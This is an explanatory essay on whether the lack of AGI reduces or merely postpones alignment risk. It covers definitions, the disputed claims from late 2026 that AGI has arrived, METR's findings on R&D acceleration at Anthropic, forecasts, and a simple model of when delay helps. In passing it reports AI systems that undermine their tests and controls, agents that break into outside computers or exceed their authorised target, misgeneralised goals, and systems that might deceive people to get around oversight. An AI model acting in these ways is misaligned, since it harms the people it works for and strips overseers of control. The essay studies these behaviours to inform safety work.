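# Does the Absence of AGI Reduce Alignment Risk or Only Postpone It?

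## The question and the ideas it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, such as planning, writing or analysing data. By most definitions, nobody has built one yet, but much of the worry about AI concerns AGI, above all the possibility that such a system would pursue goals its makers never intended. People who study the matter give three different answers about how much safety the absence of AGI provides.

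One answer is that without AGI there is little to fear from misaligned AI for now, and researchers have time to prepare. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a simple version of this argument. To threaten humanity, an AI system would probably need to carry out long plans in the world or invent powerful technologies. Either would require understanding many fields at once, which GPT-3, a language model of the time, could not do. Delay would also give researchers longer to work on the problem. Models have changed a great deal since 2022, but a more cautious version of this judgement persists. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that February, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, that current systems posed no immediate risk of escaping human control, but that decisions made today will shape whether future systems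 do.

That addition suggests a less comfortable answer, that the absence of AGI only postpones the danger. If the danger comes from building AGI, the lack of disaster so far shows only that nobody has built it yet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, holds an extreme form of this view. MIRI's *The Problem* says that human extinction is the default outcome unless governments halt development. On that view, a few more years without AGI are useful only if somebody uses them to change course.

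The remaining answer is that systems short of AGI already carry risk. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that AI safety incidents now affect millions of users around the world. Some systems also behave in ways that undermine the tests and controls around them, which they interpret as an early warning of loss of control. The figure of millions does not separate malfunctions from deliberate misuse, such as cyber attacks and faked nude images, so it is better evidence that AI does harm than that AI is misaligned.

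People who see little risk for now and people who think the risk is only postponed can fully agree about today's systems. They disagree about whether waiting lowers the danger or leaves it unchanged. People who point to existing harm reject the premise that the present is safe, but they can also believe that the absence of AGI only postpones the risk it would bring.

### The terms

A narrow system does one task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking web search results or playing chess. A general-purpose system handles many kinds of task. A chatbot, for example, can summarise a letter, write computer code and suggest a holiday route. The border is not sharp. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure of many classes of biological molecule, which looks like a narrow task, but Bengio and colleagues count it as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of this sort to other work, such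 as designing new peptides.

Many general-purpose systems are now agents, which are AI systems that can plan, use tools such as a web browser, and act towards a goal with little human supervision. For example, an agent can buy a train ticket, while a chatbot can only recommend a train. This matters for safety because an agent's error can take effect before anyone has seen it.

AGI is harder to define. Informally, it would be a system that an employer could put into any desk job and that would learn the work as a capable new employee does. Published definitions differ in how much they require. The glossary of the international report defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define it as a system that can perform any task that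 humans can routinely perform. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* requires only that a system be as capable as humans on a wide variety of tasks. A system that drafts contracts and proves theorems but cannot reliably count the objects in a photograph might meet this last definition, but it would fail the one from Google DeepMind. Whether AGI is absent therefore depends partly on the definition. Superintelligence is a further stage, at which a system far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field.

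Alignment means that an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. For example, if a user asks an email assistant to decline an invitation politely and it does so, it is aligned in this small matter. "Pursues" describes the system's behaviour and need not imply an inner life. Developers and users may want different things, and some writers also include the intentions of whole communities or society, so it is always fair to ask whose intentions a system is aligned with.

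Alignment risk is the chance that a system causes serious harm because it pursues something other than what people intended. For example, the owner of a small firm might tell an agent to tidy the company's files, and the agent might delete the only copy of the accounts because it was trying to free up disk space when the owner wanted the files organized. Misuse is the use of an AI system to cause harm on purpose, as when a swindler has a chatbot write a convincing message in the name of a bank. The chatbot does what its user wants, and a system more faithful to its user would serve the swindler better. Research on alignment in this sense therefore does not automatically reduce misuse, and the number of frauds is little evidence about alignment.

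The most serious form of alignment risk is loss of control, in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues name three factors that together would make this possible: the system has capabilities that could undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people deploy it where it has, or can gain, the access to do damage. The reassuring view of the present rests mostly on the first factor, because today's systems may well lack those capabilities. The propensity can come from misalignment, but a person could also design or instruct a system to escape control, in which case the same event would involve both misuse and loss of control.

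A timeline is an estimate of how long it will take AI to reach a given level. In 2022, for example, the forecasting website Metaculus gave even odds of AGI by 2041. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) distinguishes a hard takeoff, which is swift and breaks with everything before it, from a soft takeoff, which is slow and incremental and leads to relatively stable machines.

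For a new railway line, the timeline would be the forecast of its opening day, and the takeoff would be the speed at which the towns along it grow once trains are running. Neither determines the other, since AGI could arrive late and still lead to a hard takeoff. Someone who says that AGI is decades away therefore hasn't told us how long people would have to react when it came.

### A misaligned system that plays one game

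Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment showing that misalignment does not require general ability. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game, and the coin was in the same place throughout training. When the researchers tested the agent on levels where they had moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

The agent could still find its way through a level, but it pursued the wrong goal, because getting the coin and going to the coin's usual place had earned the same reward during training. This is called goal misgeneralisation, which means that a system learns a wrong goal that fits its training data and keeps pursuing it in new situations.

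The case caused no harm, and it is evidence that narrow systems can be misaligned, which is a much weaker claim than that they are dangerous. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats loss of control as a risk that does not apply to narrow systems. The study uses this as a rule for deciding which legal provisions concern general-purpose AI and does not present it as an experimental result. The rule is reasonable, since a game-playing program with the wrong goal cannot resist being switched off. But a narrow system could still do serious damage, because a ranking program with a faulty goal may reach a great many people while remaining under human control.

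### What "absence of AGI" can mean

The phrase covers three quite different situations, and an argument that is sound for one of them may fail for another.

The absence of AGI usually means that nobody has built it yet. All three answers apply to this meaning, and the dispute between preparation and postponement is most active here because both sides think AGI will, or at least might, be built.

A different claim is that nobody will ever build AGI. Technical progress might stall for good. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will plateau near its present level by 2030, but they also consider a dramatic acceleration plausible, and a plateau in 2030 might not last. Governments might also forbid AGI, as MIRI wants. If AGI is never built, any danger specific to it is avoided rather than postponed, but the harm from lesser systems remains. *Preparing Despite Uncertainty*, an essay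 from the effective altruism community, argues that narrow AI's influence on who holds power would still matter if AGI did not arrive soon. A few corporations already control the leading models and the computing power and data behind them, and governments use AI surveillance to tighten their hold. Most of this involves people using AI for their own ends, so it bears more on the risks of AI in general than on alignment.

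In the third situation, general ability would be spread across many limited services, with no single general system. Drexler (2019) developed this possibility at book length in *Reframing Superintelligence*, calling it comprehensive AI services. In his example, a translation service could draw on immense knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology and still only translate text. If enough such services existed, including services that develop new services, society would have the use of general intelligence without an AGI agent. Drexler regarded this as a safer route, but he warned that the services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build. Some four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that his model fitted the era of large language models quite well, even though the technology had developed in ways he had not foreseen.

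Tomašev and colleagues consider the same possibility with agents in place of services, and they are more worried by it. They call the result a patchwork AGI. In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent divides up the work and later assembles the report. Another searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. If a network could do this for enough kinds of work, it might do what AGI is supposed to do, even though none of its agents could do so alone.

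Cost could push the world toward this patchwork without anyone planning it, because businesses often prefer a cheap specialized model to an expensive one that can do everything. *Position* (2026), a paper on systems of coordinated agents, also argues that enlarging a single model is not the only path to AGI. It says, however, that the field still lacked a concrete theoretical proof that agent systems are superior overall, and it tries to supply one through its derivations. For now, the patchwork remains a serious but unproven hypothesis.

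If the hypothesis is right, it undermines an assumption behind the advice to wait, which is that everyone will know when to stop waiting. Developers can test a single system before they release it, but a patchwork might have no clear moment of arrival, and Tomašev and colleagues fear that people would not recognise it at once. Someone could then truthfully say that no laboratory had built an AGI, and draw a conclusion about safety that no longer held.

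### Where the question came from

The modern dispute dates from about 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He argued that a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily have benevolent goals, and that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources. The book soon found readers outside philosophy. That September, the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at the university, published an interview, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014). *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviewed the book for the journal *Futures*, and its title suggests that the subject's standing was still unsettled. Critics replied that the worry was premature, since nobody knew what such machines would look like or whether they would be built soon.

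Governments took up the argument in 2023. That November, the United Kingdom held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the governments that attended commissioned the series of international reports that includes the assessment by Bengio and his colleagues. US senators held a forum on risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios". UN Secretary-General António Guterres acknowledged that many researchers were calling AI an existential threat.

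Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm.

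## Whether AGI is still absent, and whether the label matters

All three answers assume that AGI is absent, which some of the people closest to the technology disputed in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, qualified as AGI, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026). They could be right under one definition of AGI and wrong under another, because the main definitions measure different things.

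### Three definitions and the models of late 2026

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for AGI, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) likens to the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The scale combines performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks it does that well). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set out the thresholds in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). A "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The Go-playing program AlphaGo is a Virtuoso, but only a narrow one. The general systems of about 2024 were still below Competent, at a level called "Emerging".

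By late 2026, the best models had far surpassed the average skilled adult in some fields. The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* lists OpenAI's own results for Astra, which include 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. In late November, thezvi's newsletter *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's model Claude and a mathematician, Levent Alpoge, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The same issue describes AI systems as still remarkably bad at writing. If both claims are right, a system can help solve a problem that no mathematician had solved and still write worse than an ordinary professional.

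This unevenness makes "most tasks" the difficult part of the test. Somebody would have to list the tasks and find out how well skilled adults do them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the work of Morris and colleagues, argues that existing efforts don't cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare systems robustly with people. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scale recognises only two kinds of breadth, narrow and general, and propose five. With a yes-or-no measure of breadth, two people can agree about everything Astra does and still disagree about whether it is general. It is reasonable to call Astra a Competent AGI, at least for desk work, but nobody has demonstrated that it is one.

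Hendrycks and colleagues tried to replace such judgements with a score. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), they require an AGI to be at least as versatile and skilled in mental work as an educated adult. They score ten abilities, including mathematics, memory and speed, each worth ten points out of a hundred. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of ability tests. A system with all hundred points is an AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

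These figures do not necessarily apply to the models of late 2026, but they show which improvements would raise a model's score. Astra cannot score higher than GPT-5 in mathematics, however many research problems it solves, because GPT-5 already had all ten points. A model that still scored nothing for storing memories could reach 90% at most. The impressive results of 2026 are weak evidence of AGI on this definition because so many of them are in mathematics and programming.

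Hendrycks and colleagues fixed the ten abilities in advance, so a developer cannot pass a system by testing it only on what it does well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the score with this strength but identifies two gaps. The definition leaves out the ability to act autonomously, and it does not specify whether a system passes if it performs only when prompted. Leaving out autonomy is a serious omission for a study of risk, because a system could score 100% and be unable to run a project by itself, while a much lower-scoring agent could do damage over several days of unsupervised work.

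Economic definitions of AGI emphasize autonomy and usefulness. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, applies the same idea to programming. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as an AI that the leading AI company would dismiss all its programmers to keep, if the alternative were doing without AI for coding. This standard is much lower than the charter's because it covers only one occupation.

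No model of late 2026 clearly meets the charter's definition. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Astra succeeded 72.6% of the time, so somebody would still have to check its work. Real jobs may be harder than such tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examined data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI and found that it handles much shorter tasks in practice than benchmarks suggest. He thinks this is because benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which excludes most of the mess of ordinary work. Newer models do not always narrow this gap. In *AI #197*, thezvi judged that GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor that OpenAI released in November, was more intelligent but in many ways less useful.

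### The argument over Astra

Huang did not define AGI when he announced its arrival. In his post, he congratulated OpenAI, mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia processors behind Astra and promised 400,000 more. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* points out that he had announced AGI before and had recently dismissed the term as more or less meaningless. He also has a financial interest in the claim, because his company sells the chips. He could still be right, but his announcement adds little evidence that AGI exists.

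Brockman was vaguer than the headlines suggested. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* quotes him as saying that OpenAI was moving into an "AGI era", but he left open whether the era began with Astra, its predecessor or a future model. On this account, AGI has no particular arrival date, which may be a sensible way to describe gradual progress but is hard to test.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims made for language models, rejected the announcement, saying that Huang had given neither evidence nor definitions and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus shared a ten-point definition and said that Astra met only one or two points. In 2022 he had described AGI as flexible and general intelligence, with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. Reliability is a demanding condition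 because a system can get a high average score and still fail unpredictably on easy cases.

OpenAI also reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Tribune. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, game-like environments in which the player has to work out the rules. Scores on such a test depend partly on the harness, the software that shows the model what is happening, passes on its moves and manages its context.

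Context is the material a model can use at a given moment, and the amount is limited. During a long game, the harness determines which earlier moves and observations stay available. This probably matters a great deal when the player learns the rules by trial and error, since a model that loses its early discoveries has to make them again. A good harness can therefore make up for some of the weakness in memory that Hendrycks and colleagues measured.

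A high score can therefore reflect the harness as well as the model. The combination matters for assessing danger, because people deploy models with tools and memory aids. But OpenAI's 99.9% is a result on one kind of puzzle, and it does not establish that a system can do most human work.

Brockman's claim also had no official consequences, and no authority had to decide whether he was right. Constantin notes that the American government's review of such models is voluntary and does not clear them for release, and that Europe has no pre-release check.

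### The pace of development at Anthropic

If AGI is still absent, it matters how soon it could arrive. The most detailed outside evidence comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, let METR staff examine internal data and interview employees from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

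METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The central measurement was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

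That estimate depends on some debatable choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative methods and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also acknowledged that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real work. Naam's objection to benchmarks also applies here.

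METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported being around 12 times as productive with the newest internal model. METR gave these polls very little weight, because people answered them quickly and one person's faster work does not make the whole company equally fast. Most of the benefit came from AI assisting human researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

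Outsiders cannot fully check any of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors speed up. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident. The public also sees the newest systems late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that the acceleration is much harder to see without the unreleased models. People who use the products on sale to estimate the distance to AGI are therefore relying on somewhat old information.

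METR's findings suggest that systems short of AGI may already be bringing it closer, though they do not establish that AGI exists. The time left for preparation could therefore shrink as those systems improve. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of publicly available models relevant to AI R&D were also becoming harder to measure.

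### How far off forecasters think it is

The AI Futures Project responded to METR within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. So even these forecasters, whose timelines are among the shortest in the field, think AI cannot yet replace human researchers.

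*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts hardly changed in August. The group then interpreted METR's assessment as implying that AI had already raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Under their most aggressive model, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4%.

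The group used several methods to revise its forecast. A simple projection of the recent improvement in AI's research judgement pointed to the second half of 2027, and a projection from workers' own reports of how much AI helped them pointed to mid-2028. Among the runs of the group's main model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Since the METR assessment was the biggest reason for the change, the new forecast does not independently support METR's findings. If METR overestimated the acceleration, the forecast is probably too early. Naam thinks such forecasts are badly wrong. He says the length of real tasks that AI completes at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than these forecasts predict.

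AI researchers as a group have expected a longer wait. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

These forecasts may differ partly because "every task" includes physical work, while the AI Futures Project's milestone concerns white-collar jobs. Timing probably matters too, since the researchers answered about three years before METR published its assessment.

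Metaculus deals with the problem of definition by asking two questions, one about "weakly general AI" and a stricter one about the first general AI system. To meet the stricter criteria, a system must, among other things, assemble a model car from instructions. A newspaper might still report both forecasts as being about AGI.

### Whether the danger depends on the label

For many purposes it makes no difference whether a system is an AGI. TechRadar gives the example of an AI doctor, which needs to diagnose an illness and suggest a treatment but doesn't need to understand the whole universe. The same reasoning applies to harm. A system needs hacking skill to break into a hospital's computers, but it doesn't need to be able to compose a symphony.

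Three abilities matter especially for loss of control: working for a long time without supervision, attacking computer systems, and doing AI research. They may arrive at different times, which a single date for AGI would conceal. OpenAI reports that Astra got a perfect score on a hacking test but failed more than a quarter of the tasks in a test of ordinary computer use. In AI research, models help substantially but still depend on people for the most important steps.

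An AI system that works at the level of an average professional in nearly every office job could qualify as a Competent AGI. A system that is very bad at most of those jobs but can find and exploit weaknesses in almost any computer network would not qualify, yet a misaligned version of it might be more dangerous. Someone who waited for AGI before taking precautions would be unprepared for the second system.

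METR (2026) applied this kind of reasoning to AI research in its May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report. It agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but found Anthropic's argument for this inadequate. It objected, among other things, that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it, and that this speedup could also add to the danger.

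Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI's acceleration of AI research, and the threshold does not depend on whether anyone has built AGI. Cotra (2026) summarises its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress must be, or look set to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI automating research must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

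Crossing a threshold of this kind is a warning and does not mean that disaster is near. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, although it thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Risk also depends on a system's propensities as well as its abilities. After agents broke into outside computers during tests in 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, while Astra, a later and more capable model, did so in none, although these results come from OpenAI's own test.

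Full generality may still deserve special attention, even though dangerous abilities arrive earlier, because it would remove the need for human help. As long as an AI system lacks an important ability, it depends on people to supply it, and those people may notice a problem, refuse to continue or be unavailable. At Anthropic, for example, human researchers still make the most important contributions and could in principle stop a project that worried them. A company that had replaced all its researchers with AI would have lost that check, even if its new system were no better than the old one at hacking or other dangerous tasks.

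This is a good reason to keep the concept, but it does not make AGI a clear boundary between safety and danger. A system that falls short of AGI might hire or deceive people to do what it cannot, or use another AI system that has the missing skill. But AGI as most people define it covers only cognitive tasks, so even a complete AGI might need people to repair its computers or build new ones. Human control could also weaken before anyone lost their job. If researchers approved whatever an AI system proposed because they could no longer follow its reasoning, the company would still need their signatures but could not count on them to catch mistakes.

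## Reducing a risk and postponing it

Suppose AGI carries a 20% chance of catastrophe no matter when somebody builds it, and it arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The delay only postpones the risk, because the chance of such a catastrophe before 2035 falls from 20% to zero but the chance that it ever happens is still 20%.

Delay postpones a risk if the chance that a catastrophe ever happens stays the same, and reduces it if that chance falls. Delay can also increase the risk if something makes a catastrophe more likely in the meantime. We cannot tell these cases apart from a forecast for the next few years, because the danger from AGI in those years falls in all three.

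Postponement still has some value. If a catastrophe comes in 2040 instead of 2030, people who would have died in 2030 get ten more years of life. But if AGI would have gone well, the same delay makes them wait ten years longer for its benefits, perhaps including a medicine they needed. Simple models usually leave out both effects and include only the chance that humanity survives.

Whether a delay reduces risk also depends on which catastrophes one counts. A delay might give researchers time to make AGI much safer, while a nuclear war or an engineered plague became more likely to happen first. The risk from AGI would then be lower, but the total risk from all causes might be higher.

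### State risk and step risk

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition, and it grows for as long as the condition lasts. A step risk comes from moving from one condition to another, and it does not grow with time. The philosopher Toby Ord calls step risks "transition risks" in *The Precipice* (2020).

Faulty wiring in a house is a state risk, since every night brings another chance of fire. Lighting an old boiler for the first time is a step risk, since the boiler may explode when lit. Waiting a year to light it makes it no safer unless somebody repairs it first.

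The Effective Altruism Forum entry *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk. If nobody tries to deflect them, the chance that one of a given size hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance by 2029. People therefore have some reason to end a state risk as soon as they can. A step risk gives no general reason to hurry or to wait, because the danger of a transition does not usually depend on how long it takes. The case for waiting depends on whether anything useful happens before the transition.

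The same entry suggests that AI may be the clearest example of a step risk. This description fits well if nearly all the danger lies in switching on the first AGI, but less well if misaligned systems stay in use for years and have a new chance to do harm every day. Not all man-made dangers are step risks. A world with large nuclear arsenals faces some chance of war each year, even if nobody invents anything new.

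### When waiting helps

A short calculation shows how the risk from AGI trades off against other existential risks. Let m be the background hazard, the chance per year of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AGI. An existential catastrophe kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Let x be the chance that AGI would cause such a catastrophe if somebody built it now. Safety research lowers x at a rate r, so if r is 0.1, x falls by about 10% of its current value each year.

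The model treats AGI as though it led straight to superintelligence. If AGI goes well, it is powerful enough to end the background hazard for good, and if it goes badly, humanity dies out. When people wait T years before building it, humanity has to survive the wait and then survive AGI:

survival = exp(−mT) × (1 − x(T))

The term exp(−mT) is the chance of surviving T years at a constant hazard m, and x(T) is the AGI risk that remains after the wait. The total risk is one minus the overall chance of survival.

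To see whether a little more waiting would help, one can compare its benefit with its cost. The AGI risk falls at a rate of r × x per year. Meanwhile, other catastrophes happen at a rate of m per year. They reduce the final chance of survival only in cases where AGI would have gone well, which have a probability of 1 − x. Waiting therefore helps as long as

r × x > m × (1 − x)

and rearranging this gives

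x > m / (m + r)

Differentiating the survival formula with respect to T gives the same condition. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calls it the safety-versus-exposure condition and credits it to Binder (2021) and Bostrom (2026). Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

If the AGI risk falls by 10% a year and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the threshold is 0.001 / 0.101, or about 1%. Humanity should then wait to build AGI until the risk has fallen to that level.

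If r is zero, the threshold is 100%, and waiting never helps, however dangerous AGI is. This follows from the assumptions that AGI will never get any safer and that other dangers will keep threatening humanity until somebody builds it. The dispute between preparation and postponement is therefore largely about r.

The threshold also depends on whose survival counts. A government that feared destruction in a nuclear war might put its own background hazard at 1% a year. With the same rate of safety progress, it would accept an AGI risk of about 9%, when humanity as a whole should wait until the risk falls to 1%. Better safety techniques could then lead such a government to go ahead sooner. If a newly published method cut the risk from 12% to 8%, the government would go ahead at once. Without the method, it would have waited about three years and gone ahead at 9%, so in this example the method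 still reduces the risk slightly. The result would be worse if other countries could have used those years to persuade the government to wait longer.

### Ten years of delay in three cases

Suppose that building AGI today would carry a 20% risk and that everyone waits ten years. The table shows the result for three combinations of safety progress and background hazard.

| Yearly fall in AGI risk | Background hazard per year | AGI risk after ten years | Total risk |
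|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% (r = 0.1) | 0.1% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| None (r = 0) | 0.1% | 20% | 20.8% |
| About 10% (r = 0.1) | 2% | 7.4% | 24.2% |

In the top row, ten years of research multiply the AGI risk by exp(−1), or 0.368, reducing it from 20% to 7.4%. The chance of surviving the wait is exp(−0.01), or 0.990, and the chance that AGI then goes well is 0.926. Multiplying the two gives a survival chance of 0.917, so the delay cuts the total risk from 20% to about 8%.

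If there is no safety progress during a ten-year wait, the risk from AGI is still 20%, and the chance of disaster from other causes during the wait raises the total to about 21%. The wait has only postponed the AGI risk, and it leaves humanity slightly worse off than if it had built AGI immediately.

The bottom row is the strongest case against judging a delay by its effect on AI alone. Safety research goes as well as in the top row, and the AGI risk falls by more than half. But with a background hazard of 2% a year, humanity has an 18% chance of not surviving the decade, so the total risk rises to about 24%.

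Some delay would help even at that hazard, because the risk from AGI starts at 20%, above the threshold of about 17%. The best wait is a little under two years, but it lowers the total risk only from 20% to 19.7%. After nearly four years, humanity would be worse off than with no wait. With the smaller background hazard in the top row, the best wait is about 30 years, and the total risk falls to about 4%. The best wait for the same research programme therefore depends heavily on dangers unrelated to AGI.

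These figures assume that safety research lowers the risk by the same percentage every year. Real research may stall for a long time and then succeed suddenly, in which case waiting could seem useless for years and still reduce the risk in the end. The model also assumes that a well-behaved AGI ends every other danger. If it ended only some of them, building it early would provide less protection, so a longer wait would do less harm.

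### How dangerous the rest of the world is

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* estimates that state risks add up to roughly 0.003% a year. This is far below a background hazard of 2% a year, which would give humanity an 86% chance of dying out within a century. Most of the paper's estimates come from Ord's *The Precipice*, which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe per century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, the same from climate change, and about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes together, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. The total also includes other environmental damage and natural pandemics.

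For comparison, the paper guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would carry a 50% risk and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve. One point a year is some 300 times the yearly state risk. If there were no other dangers, humanity could wait centuries before the state risk added up to a serious danger.

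Both numbers for AI are described in the paper as rough, but they are so far apart that this part of the argument would hold despite a large error. A year of research that reduced the risk by only a tenth of a point would still remove about 30 times as much risk as the year added, though the conclusion fails if research achieves almost nothing.

Including other new technologies makes the comparison much closer. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and his figures for unforeseen and other man-made dangers are similar. Together they come to about 8%, not far below his 10% for AI. These non-AI risks are mostly step risks, because they arise when people develop a technology such as a new form of synthetic biology.

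A risk of 8% spread evenly over a hundred years is a little under 0.1% a year, which is close to the background hazard in the example with the 1% threshold. A percentage point of safety progress a year would still be about eleven times as large. But inventions do not arrive evenly. If the whole 8% fell within a single decade, the hazard would be almost 0.9% a year, and a year of delay would gain very little. The case for delay therefore depends on when the other dangerous technologies arrive as well as on how dangerous they are.

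This suggests an argument for hurrying. An aligned superintelligence built before the other technologies appeared would help humanity deal with them. If superintelligence came last, humanity would have to get through all the others unaided and then face AI as well. But hurrying leaves less time for alignment research, which could cancel the benefit.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* favors changing the order in which technologies arrive by slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the protective ones, which Bostrom called differential technological development. Funders might, for example, hold back work on deadly pathogens and put the money into vaccines. That would lower the background hazard, and in the two-risk model a lower hazard makes a longer wait for AGI worthwhile. But this approach would require international cooperation, which may be hard to achieve, according to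 the paper.

According to the paper, diminishing returns should eventually matter. Cutting a 50% risk by one percentage point reduces it by 2%. If the risk kept falling by 2% of its current value each year, the yearly gain would shrink as the risk did. With a background hazard of 0.1%, the threshold would be just under 5%, and humanity would reach it after nearly 120 years. Even this pessimistic version of the estimate supports a long but finite wait.

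Systems short of AGI could also change the calculation by raising or lowering the background hazard. The hazard rises if a chatbot helps a terrorist design a pathogen, and falls if AI speeds up work on vaccines. An estimate made in 2020 may therefore not hold over a decade in which such systems improve quickly.

### Danger from AI during the wait

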